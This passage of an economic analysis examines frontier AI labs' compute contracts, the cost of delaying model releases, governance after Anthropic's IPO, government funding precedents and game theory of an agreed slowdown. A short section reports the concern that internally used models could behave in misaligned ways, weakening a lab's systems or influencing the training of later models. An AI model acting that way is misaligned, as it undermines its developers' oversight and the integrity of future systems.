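| A first period, then 90 days' notice | $22–50 billion | $1.8–4.2 billion |
| Three to six months | about $40 billion | about $3.3 billion |

The contracts cover different chips and buyers, and some prices are based only on the power that reaches the computers, while others may be based on the whole site's power. Even so, a lab that wants to be able to stop paying seems to pay two to four times as much.

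A lab that rents one gigawatt of computing capacity on a long contract at $12 billion a year owes $1 billion a month, or $33 million a day, whether or not it has anything to sell. The cost of delaying a new model is therefore the extra money the model would have brought in, not the rent.

Suppose half the gigawatt serves customers and the other half goes to research. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million a year per megawatt. If the lab's new model would earn that much, the cost of delaying its release depends on how much the old model still earns.

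| The old model earns, per megawatt-year | Revenue lost per month of delay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.1 billion |
| $30 million | $830 million |
| $45 million | $210 million |

If a thorough safety test takes 100 specialists, at $1 million a year each, and 1% of the lab's computing, a month of testing costs $18 million. The delay costs 11 to 114 times as much. These numbers are invented, except for the rent and the $50 million, but the gap is so wide that other plausible numbers would rarely close it.

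A lab in a hurry therefore has much more reason to shorten a test than to make it cheaper. Hiring another 100 specialists to finish two weeks early would cost about $8 million a month and save over $100 million in the mildest case. But extra staff can speed up only tests that can be divided among them, and some dangers appear only after weeks of use.

The lab may also weigh the delay against the damage an accident would do to its own business. If an accident would cost the lab $20 billion, a month's delay costing $830 million is worthwhile only if the extra testing makes an accident at least 4 percentage points less likely. The lab may leave harm to other people out of this calculation, and insurance might not cover that harm. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors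 include human extinction*).

A long compute contract matters most when customers leave. Suppose a lab rents one megawatt of computing capacity for $12 million a year and earns $30 million a year from the customers who use it. If a rival's better model takes those customers, a lab that can return the megawatt is $18 million a year worse off, while a lab locked into a long contract is $30 million worse off. The second lab can give the idle chips to its researchers, but their work won't bring in revenue in time to cover this year's rent.

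Anthropic's bill is much larger than the one in the example. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is $5.9 billion a month, while its revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter, so it has to grow just to cover these payments. But the $122 billion it held before its listing would cover them for about 20 months with no sales, so one late model would hurt Anthropic without endangering it.

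Two other things reduce the pressure. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft fall due only as those companies deliver the capacity, so a late data centre postpones part of the bill. Kahn reports that Anthropic is also offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. These customers can't leave as soon as a rival releases something better.

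### Why a lab might keep its best model back

When every chip is busy, a lab can earn more by selling a new model to only some of its customers. Suppose the new model needs five times as much computing per task as the old one, which earns $50 million per megawatt. Most customers would pay three times as much for the better answers, so a megawatt running the new model for them would earn only $30 million. A few customers, such as financial traders, would pay ten times as much, and a megawatt serving them would earn $100 million. The lab should sell the new model to the traders and keep everyone else on the old one. If it had idle chips, it would release the new model to everyone, because those chips would otherwise earn nothing.

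Labs already make some exclusive deals of this kind. According to Patel, the trading firm Jane Street has an exclusive contract with OpenAI for an "Ultrafast" mode of GPT-5.6. Jane Street is buying speed rather than a secret model, but the reason is probably similar, since a faster answer can be worth far more to a trader than to an office worker.

A lab's own researchers compete with its customers for the same chips. If they use a megawatt that could have earned $50 million from customers, it costs the lab that $50 million, even though the rent is only $12 million. This makes sense if the model speeds up research enough, as Anthropic seems to think it does. Mowshowitz interprets its stock-market filing to mean that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using its AI to improve its AI, and that rivals will beat it if it fails to do so.

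No lab could withhold all its models from customers for long. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a lab that used all its computing power for training would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's computing. A lab that served only its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. A lab near its economic ceiling is even less able to withhold models, because it can't replace lost sales with investors' money. Google DeepMind could keep a model internal for longer than OpenAI could, if Alphabet were willing to bear the cost.

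A model withheld from customers can still be dangerous when the lab uses it internally. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. The company warned investors that misaligned behaviour in this internal work could weaken its systems or affect the training of later models. If a lab does its most careful testing just before a public release, and a shortage of computing power delays that release, its staff may rely on the model for months before anyone completes those tests.

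### OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI's clearest recent change of priorities came in early December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He called it a critical time for ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including planned advertising, so that employees could work on improving the chatbot. A week later, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap promised a series of releases beginning "fairly soon" and described the alert as a normal way to focus a company that was doing "a bazillion things" (Nolan, 2025, *Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*).

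Fear of rivals explains this better than a shortage of cash. Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT, and Anthropic had become a favourite of business customers, especially programmers. OpenAI postponed its advertisements, which a company desperate for money would have rushed out. The episode suggests that a lab that feels threatened first drops projects that don't help its main product. Safety research whose benefits lie several models ahead could therefore be at risk, although the reports of the memo do not say that Altman postponed any.

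*Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had returned to advertising by mid-February 2026, showing ads to people who used ChatGPT free or on the cheapest subscription. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said in the article that a web search costs Google almost nothing, while an answer from a language model costs considerably more. Advertising therefore gives a lab a reason to offer a small, cheap model very widely, but it is less likely to cover the cost of giving away the most expensive model.

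OpenAI also missed several of its own targets, including a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and a revenue goal for the first quarter of 2026, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's board, like Friar, questioned Altman's strategy of committing to ever more computing. Friar and Altman denied that they disagreed, but Altman reportedly also wanted to go public sooner than Friar, who doubted that OpenAI could meet a public company's reporting requirements in 2026. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027, which is closer to the view attributed to Friar.

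None of these reports links the missed targets to the timing of a release. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.5, which led several benchmarks, but it was already releasing models quickly before it missed any targets. The missed targets are better evidence of the pressure on OpenAI's managers than of how they responded to it.

### What Amodei said about commercial pressure

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible". He said Anthropic was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year, and that it made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports an earlier remark by Amodei that Anthropic would "lose and stop existing as a company" if it stood aside.

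Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round days before Amodei described this pressure, so it was not short of cash. The pressure comes from having to grow as fast as investors and suppliers expect, and a lab can feel it strongly even when it has plenty of cash. This is one reason to doubt that labs will become careless only when they reach an economic ceiling. However, Amodei's remarks also promote Anthropic as the careful company, so they aren't neutral evidence, and he didn't say which decisions the pressure changed.

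In at least one case, Anthropic accepted a commercial loss rather than agree to a large customer's terms. It refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns in its filing that the dispute could make other customers delay or abandon purchases. But restricting how a customer may use a model is easier than holding the model back, because the company can continue its other sales.

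### Models that stayed inside in 2026

Patel said that by mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back their strongest models. OpenAI had not released Astra and had stopped training for two weeks. Anthropic had not released what its safety assessment called "Model 2", which many people believed was the next version of its Mythos model. Patel blamed safety concerns and regulation that the labs had supported. He expected their revenue per megawatt to stall or decline as other companies' models became competitive again, although he did not think the two labs had fallen behind.

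Patel is an outside analyst, and his judgement of the labs' finances was not always right. In the same interview he reported a belief that OpenAI might turn a profit in the third quarter, but it lost more than $10 billion that quarter. If he was right about Astra, though, a company losing money at that rate kept its best product off the market for a time. Based on the cost of delay alone, we would expect the company to release it immediately.

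A shortage of computing power could also explain it. Patel said that the price of computing had begun to rise, and a very large model is expensive to serve. To outsiders, a lab that withholds a model because it is dangerous looks much like a lab that lacks the chips to run it, and both have reason to cite safety. They could distinguish the two when new data centres open, because a lab short of chips would then widen access, while a lab worried about danger would wait until it had better safeguards.

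The delay to Astra was short. Mowshowitz wrote in October that "Astra was impressive" and listed it among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. He also mentioned issues with how long Anthropic keeps data from customers who use its Fable model. If he is right, the conditions a lab attaches to a model can reduce its sales even after release, and a lab near its ceiling would have reason to relax them.

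### Does going public add to the pressure?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised a record $81 billion, and the company raised another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said that an obsession with safety was part of the company's DNA. Critics expect the listing to test this, mainly because of the new pressure to deliver profits, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

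If a listed company holds a model for six more weeks of testing, the missing revenue may turn a good quarter into a disappointing one, and the share price falls the same day. As with the airlines, the danger may be greatest when a short delay is enough to make the company miss its forecast.

Anthropic's founders designed its shares so that investors can't do much about a disappointing quarter except sell. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) calls the arrangement "novel". It has five classes of shares:

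| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, together at most 49.9% | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
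| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October it had four trustees and one vacant seat. The trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people and a stated public purpose. Directors who delay a profitable model can therefore cite a duty that directors of an ordinary company do not have.

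*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains why the founders' control is durable. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares and could give away 98% without losing a say over the Class F vote. That vote ends only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, the Class F share is voted in proportion to the Class A votes, so disagreement among the founders would give the public real influence.

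Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $31 billion at the company's early December valuation. Even after giving away 80%, each would still have about $6 billion in shares. The arrangement protects the founders from dismissal and leaves them with a large financial interest in growth.

People disagree about whether the trust could stop a release. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that it still technically has the power to delay or block one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about AI risks, objects that the trustees have no authority over daily decisions, and a former Anthropic employee doubted that the trust has any meaningful power. Both sides can be right, because choosing most of the directors gives the trust great influence over the company's general direction, but replacing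 directors is a slow way to decide whether a particular model is released. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and describes it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

Freedom from shareholder control does not by itself make a company careful. Mark Zuckerberg holds similar control over Meta, and Meta raised the low end of its spending range in October 2026 after its free cash flow turned negative. Founders whom nobody can remove may delay a dangerous model at great expense or spend recklessly to win. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that the public can only choose whether to trust the founders and trustees to balance society's interests.

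### Creditors and suppliers don't need votes

The founders' votes do not protect them from the companies Anthropic owes money. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel Microsoft capacity that is never delivered. Anthropic would owe the same minimum payments even if it decided that a model was too dangerous to sell.

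Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on its sales. Google's $20 billion is available until the end of 2030, partly on condition that Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months reaches set targets. If revenue falls short, Google may defer that money. A long release delay could therefore reduce Anthropic's sales and then postpone its funding when it needed the money most. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets so far. Amazon's further $15 billion also rewards growth, because it depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes.

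Broadcom's $42 billion facility covers the rent on leased chips and gives Anthropic no cash. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic pays 9% interest on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the agreement. On $10 billion of notes, the difference is about $400 million a year. The interest is added to the debt each quarter instead of being paid in cash, so Anthropic pays less now and more later.

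Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX give it more freedom. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, but Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If it then decided to hold back a model and expected lower sales, it could stop paying within a few months. SpaceX has the same right, so Anthropic could lose the chips just as quickly if another customer offered more.

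## Would governments pay once companies cannot?

If suppliers, lenders and shareholders all stopped financing the labs, a government could still pay. People cite the US programmes to build the atomic bomb and land on the Moon as precedents. Both took a much smaller share of the economy than technology companies' spending on data centres does now. A government spending on that scale could keep frontier training growing for a while, but it could not replace the companies' investment.

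### What the bomb and the Moon landings cost

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion from 1942 to the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. US GDP over those four years totaled $821 billion, based on DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, so the project cost 0.23% of GDP. Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* reports that spending peaked in 1944, when the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day. That comes to $915 million for the year, or 0.41% of GDP, compared with an average of 0.16% over the other three years.

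Carey set the state's ceiling at 1% of GDP, a figure from a report that divided about three years of Manhattan Project spending by the GDP of 1945 alone. The same method would put Apollo at 1.8% of GDP. Peak annual spending was actually 0.4% of GDP. At that share, the American ceiling in 2026 is about $130 billion a year instead of $320 billion, and the cost of a single training run would reach it roughly nine to twelve months sooner.

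Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, or 0.21% of GDP over those years. The yearly funding listed in *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* gives these approximate shares:

| Budget year | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's share of GDP | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.33% | 0.35% | 0.36% | 0.34% | 0.27% | 0.20% |

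These figures are too low. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, warns that the standard yearly figures leave out buildings, staff, the tracking network and nearly $1 billion of direct costs. If the missing costs were spread across the years in the same way as the recorded ones, the peak was about 0.5%.

Neither programme shows the most that a frightened government would spend. The B-29 bomber cost more than the atomic bomb, and the whole war cost the United States about 165 times as much as the bomb. Carey also noted an estimate that nuclear weapons took 4.5% of GDP for several years after the war. That figure comes from multiplying their average share of defence spending from 1947 to 1952 (30%) by defence's share of GDP in 1952 alone (15%), so it is too high for most of the period. Even so, an arms race can push a government's spending well past 0.4% of GDP.

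Without a military threat, the ceiling on government spending may be lower. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares the two projects with federal energy research after the 1970s oil shocks. Spending on that research peaked at 0.1% of GDP. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single goal and the government as the customer, whereas energy research had several conflicting goals and its results had to sell on the market. AI has military uses, but in these two respects it is closer to energy. Government spending on AI at 0.1% of GDP would be about $32 billion a year.

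Such support can also end quickly, as it did in energy research. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to back projects that industry considered too uncertain. It closed in 1986, after energy prices had fallen.

### AI spending as a share of the economy

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five largest cloud companies will together spend more than $800 billion on capital projects in 2026. The table compares this with the public programmes, assuming a US GDP of about $32 trillion. For the labs, it uses the same rough estimates as the earlier comparison with the cloud companies' spending.

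| | Share of one year's US GDP |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project in 1944 | 0.41% |
| Apollo in 1966 | 0.4–0.5% |
| Energy research at its peak | 0.1% |
| The five companies' capital expenditure in 2026 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills in 2026 | 0.25% |
| The R&D part of those bills | 0.18% |

The 2.5% is six times the Manhattan Project's peak share, but it doesn't show that Americans would accept a public programme of that size. The companies invest because they expect to earn the money back from customers. Federal Reserve economists attribute the data-centre boom to current and expected demand for AI services in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). As long as the revenue arrives, one year's investment helps pay for the next. The Manhattan Project had no paying customers, so the government funded all of it from taxes or public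 debt, which left less money for other uses.

Railways are a better comparison for the private boom, since their investors also expected a return. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American AI buildout will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or telecommunications booms took.

For frontier training, the table supports the opposite conclusion. A public programme of $130 billion a year would add only a sixth to the five companies' capital expenditure, but it would be more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spend on R&D compute. The government could therefore raise the ceiling on training considerably if it spent the money there. Most of the money would still go to buildings and machines, as it did in the Manhattan Project. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that plant accounted for nearly three-quarters of that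 project's cost, and the Los Alamos design laboratory for only 4%.

A government might also step in to protect the economy from a collapse in AI investment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much GDP such a collapse would put at risk. Data-centre building had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because the companies import most of the equipment. Furman puts the total effect at 0.6% of GDP when the accompanying stock market gains are included. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that imports shrink the boom's contribution to growth.

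Since the model is roughly symmetric, losing both the construction and the stock market gains would subtract about the same 0.6%. That slowdown would be painful, but it would be a weak reason to rescue a lab. Losses that spread to banks and insurers could strengthen the case for a rescue.

### Guarantees, tax relief and public investment

A loan guarantee is the cheapest way for a state to raise a lab's spending ceiling, at least at first. Suppose a lab has $20 billion for data centres. If lenders will finance 60% of the cost, it can build $50 billion worth. If a government guarantee persuades them to finance 80%, it can build $100 billion worth. The government pays nothing unless the lab defaults. If the chance of default is one in five and selling the used chips would repay half of the $80 billion debt, the expected cost to taxpayers is $8 billion.

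The US Energy Department has lent to the industry's electricity suppliers. In November 2025 it announced a $1 billion loan to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy. China's government can act through banks it owns. Bank of China promised in January 2025 to provide at least 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to the AI industry over five years.

Tax relief can cost far more. In July 2025 Congress restored the right to deduct the full price of equipment in the year of purchase. A profitable company that buys $100 billion of chips can cut that year's tax bill by $21 billion, compared with about $4 billion under the usual deduction schedule. It pays more tax later, so the relief is closer to an interest-free loan than a gift. This widens the gap between labs with profitable parent companies and those without, because Alphabet gains a great deal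 while OpenAI, which has no profits to deduct from, gains little directly. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some Chinese local governments had instead cut electricity bills by as much as half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

States can also become shareholders. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. In 2024, China set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, which is about 0.25% of its annual GDP but is meant to last many years. Both investments support chip factories and help AI labs only indirectly.

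The Gulf states have invested in the labs themselves. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has put money into OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. These funds expect to make money, so they raise the limit on outside capital much as any other large investor would. The Gulf states also want data centres at home. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed to build a one-gigawatt cluster there for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

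Government purchases have been small. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For OpenAI, that maximum is 0.4% of annualized revenue as of November 2026. Some Chinese cities give small companies vouchers to spend on computing, which supports demand without favoring a particular lab.

Public computing has mostly served researchers. Scharre judged that a national research cloud in the United States could soften the effects of rising training costs but would not change the trend. China has been building a national network of data-centre hubs in its western provinces since 2022, and labs can rent that capacity.

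### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

Public guarantees became a political argument in November 2025. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help the company borrow more cheaply and cover a larger share of its costs with debt, as in the example above. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that the word had muddied her point.

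David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier labs and that others would replace any that failed. Altman then denied that OpenAI had or wanted guarantees for its data centres, and said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He added that OpenAI had discussed guarantees for American chip factories, and that governments might reasonably build their own computing capacity.

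Before this denial, OpenAI had written to the White House on 27 October to ask the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to data centres, AI servers and electrical equipment. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. None of this would have guaranteed OpenAI's own debts, so Altman's statement could be accurate, but the company was plainly asking for public help with the cost of its computing.

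If all of the five cloud companies' 2026 capital expenditure qualified for that credit, the credit would cost the government about $280 billion. As a share of GDP, that is more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak. The real cost would be lower because some of the spending is abroad. Still, a change to the tax code could commit more public money than a national project, with much less debate.

Sacks's argument depends on having several strong labs. If a ceiling drove the poorer ones out, the government would find it harder to let one of the last two fail, especially if its military used that lab's models. Lenders would know this and might lend to those two labs on easier terms before anyone had promised a guarantee.

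### A single national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *IV. The Project*, from his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that Washington would be seriously discussing such a project by 2026 or 2027.

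*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a training run the US government could fund. Berg and Ho assumed that it would spend $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP, for three years. They give 0.8% as the share that went to all of NASA at Apollo's peak. After allowing for other costs and better chips, they estimated that this would buy enough computing for a 100-day run of about 1.2×10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. They thought such a run possible by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. It would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but they expected the government to secure this by ordering suppliers to put the project first.

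Private spending has since exceeded these assumptions. In mid-2025, $244 billion a year was close to what Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend on AI hardware. It is now less than a third of the five cloud companies' capital expenditure. Shortages also mean that part of any new public money would go on higher prices. Carollo and colleagues find that the prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs have already risen.

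The government would gain more from pooling the chips that companies already own. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, enough to bring progress forward by about a year. A national project would raise the ceiling on a single training run mainly by taking computing power away from customers and rival labs. It would also need time for trial runs, and more money wouldn't shorten them much.

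Governments have so far taken smaller steps. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, links the computers and data of the Energy Department's laboratories into a platform for AI-assisted science. The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project but left the frontier labs competing with each other. China supports many rival companies. Saudi Arabia comes closer to a national champion with Humain, though Humain buys much of its technology from American companies.

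### How public money would change the labs' behaviour

Public support would affect the race differently depending on who received it.

| | Labs competing at home | Who sets the safety rules | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to all rivals | Several | Mostly the labs, within any conditions on the aid | Much as now |
| Aid to one leader | Fewer, if investors desert the rest | The leader and its sponsor | Greater, especially for military work |
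| National project | One | The government | Greatest |

Aid to every lab would raise the ceiling without changing their relative positions, so labs would have the same reasons to hurry and more computing power to do it with. Aid to one leader could ease the domestic race if it were large enough to make the others give up, but in Jensen and colleagues' model a small advantage often makes disaster more likely. A national project would end the competition between American labs. Its managers could test for an extra month without losing customers, though they might face a deadline set out of fear of another country.

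Apollo shows that a public programme can stop for safety even during a race. After a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in January 1967, NASA flew no crew until October 1968. Apollo's funding was still close to its peak in 1967, whereas a lab that held back its main product for 21 months would probably lose its investors. Congress could question NASA in public because Apollo was an open programme.

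The Manhattan Project had very little outside scrutiny. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, reported to President Roosevelt, and Wellerstein finds no sign that Roosevelt consulted anyone else before approving the programme. The first estimate was about $148 million, a fifteenth of the final cost. In February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to provide whatever the project needed, though they knew almost nothing about it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

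Secrecy also made it hard to tell who was ahead. In 1942, American officials believed Germany might be ahead in developing an atomic bomb, but the German army had decided early that year against a large weapons programme because it would be too expensive, risky and slow. AI labs can at least test each other's released models, but two secret national projects would have to rely on spies, and each might assume the other was ahead.

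Supporters of public funding can argue that it gives the state a right to inspect what it pays for. A government could make a loan guarantee conditional on outside testing, require a lab to report accidents, or take a seat on its board. These conditions would be hardest to refuse near a ceiling, when a lab has no other source of funding. They could also set a minimum standard for every lab that accepts the money, which would weaken the argument that one lab's caution only helps its rivals.

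Recent practice gives this argument little support. When the US government bought its stake in Intel, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. The 2022 law that subsidised chip factories imposed firm conditions, including a ten-year limit on expanding advanced production in China, but that limit concerned competition with China, not AI safety. As a customer, the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to remove limits on the use of its models, which suggests that a state that pays for AI may want fewer restrictions than the company would choose.

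The reasons governments give for spending also make a race between states more likely. The Congressional Research Service attributes political support for both the atomic bomb and Apollo to a perceived foreign threat. Energy research had no such threat behind it, and its funding reached only a quarter of the share of GDP that those two programmes did. A president who wanted $130 billion a year for AI would probably have to persuade Congress that China was about to win. China's leaders would hear that argument too, and could use it to justify a larger programme of their own.

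Gulf funds invest for profit, so they don't need a foreign threat to justify spending, but a lab seeking American public money has a financial reason to emphasise one. In an October 2025 letter, OpenAI presented federal support for manufacturers as a way to counter China.

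## Would tight budgets make an agreed slowdown easier?

Labs that can no longer find funders for scaling could agree to slow down. Higher costs make such an agreement easier to keep, because a lab gains less by breaking it. The agreement is harder to keep if labs have already committed money, or if the ceiling stops only the poorer labs. In 2026 several labs called for ways to jointly slow AI development, and OpenAI paused part of its training for some weeks, but none of them gave cost as a reason.

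### Two labs and the cost of scaling

Suppose two labs each decide whether to train a much larger model or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 50. A lab that scales alone gets 100 minus the cost of scaling, K, while its rival loses customers and gets −20. If both scale, neither gains an advantage, and each gets 50 minus K.

| Cost K | Both hold back | One scales alone | Both scale | Outcome |
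|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 each | 70, rival −20 | 20 each | Both scale |
| 60 | 50 each | 40, rival −20 | −10 each | Each does what it expects of the other |
| 80 | 50 each | 20, rival −20 | −30 each | Both hold back |

A lab does better by scaling when K is below 50 if its rival holds back, or below 70 if its rival scales. So when K is below 50, each lab scales whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When K is above 70, each lab holds back whatever the other does, so they need no agreement.

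When scaling costs between 50 and 70, a lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At a cost of 60, a lab should scale if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to scale. At 55, a one-in-four chance is enough. For an agreement to hold in this range, each lab only has to believe that the other will keep it.

When the cost is below 50, an agreement also needs a penalty for cheating. At a cost of 30, a lab that cheats while its rival complies gains 20. If the penalty is 60, inspectors must catch more than one cheat in three to make cheating unprofitable. At a cost of 45, the gain is only 5, and they need to catch just over one in twelve. Rising costs can therefore let inspectors enforce an agreement that they otherwise could not.

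In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) make a similar argument about the real industry. They expect local opposition to slow data centre construction in the United States, which would make training more expensive. They also think a better model attracts fewer customers than it used to, because existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. As evidence, they note that spending on Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 has levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools.

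Their second point would matter as much as the first. If scaling alone brought 80 minus K instead of 100 minus K, and the lab left behind got 0 instead of −20, the two limits would fall from 50 to 30 and from 70 to 50. Two labs facing a cost of 40 would then no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. But better models still seem to win customers, since OpenAI's Astra apparently slowed Anthropic's growth.

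### Money already committed

Only costs that a lab can still avoid should affect its decision. Suppose scaling costs 80, so both labs would hold back, but each has signed contracts that oblige it to pay 40 of that even if it doesn't scale. Holding back now saves only 40, which is less than the 50 a lab gains by scaling. Each lab therefore scales whatever the other does, and each ends up with −30 instead of the 50 it would have had without the contracts.

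The contracts do less harm if the labs can use the chips for something else. If a lab could earn 35 by renting them out or serving more customers, scaling would in effect cost it 75, and both labs would again hold back. In late 2026 a lab could probably do this, because computing was scarce. In a slump the same chips would earn little. Labs would then save little by holding back, so the race could return even though money was tight.

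Tully counts $441 billion of compute commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel, so this problem is already large. Contracts that a lab can end at short notice, like Anthropic's with SpaceX, would preserve the option of slowing down, but they generally cost more.

### When only one lab is short of money

So far, both labs in the game have had the same costs. Suppose instead that scaling costs a rich lab 30 and a poor one 80, perhaps because investors demand more from the poor lab. The poor lab then holds back whatever the rich lab does. The rich lab scales alone and gets 70, so it would lose 20 by agreeing to a slowdown.

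If scaling costs the poor lab 60, it races when the rich lab does. The rich lab then gets 20 and the poor one −10, and both would prefer an agreement that gave them 50 each. A poor lab therefore has something to offer only while it can afford to race. This is a deduction from invented numbers, but it suggests that OpenAI could bargain with Google DeepMind more easily now, with almost three years' cash in hand, than after spending most of it.

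### Investors pay for growth

An agreed slowdown would save labs money, but it might cost their shareholders more. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reported in September that AI optimism had been the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on the AI story. Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion in early December. If a slowdown reduced its share price by 10%, shareholders would lose about $220 billion, more than five times the company's annual spending on computing at the time.

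Suppose that in the game, holding back lowers the value of a lab's shares by 15, whatever its rival does. The costs at which labs stop scaling then rise from 50 and 70 to 65 and 85.

Investors have already reacted badly to the prospect of slower data centre construction. On 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, stocks lost about $3 trillion in market value (Gioino, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, 2026). Investors feared that newly elected Democratic governors would pause data centre construction. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026).

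MacCarthy and Klaus dispute that explanation. AI shares had been falling since mid-October, when the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If investors were mainly worried about overspending, they might welcome an agreement to spend less. The timing of the largest fall suggests that the election was the main cause, though both fears could have contributed.

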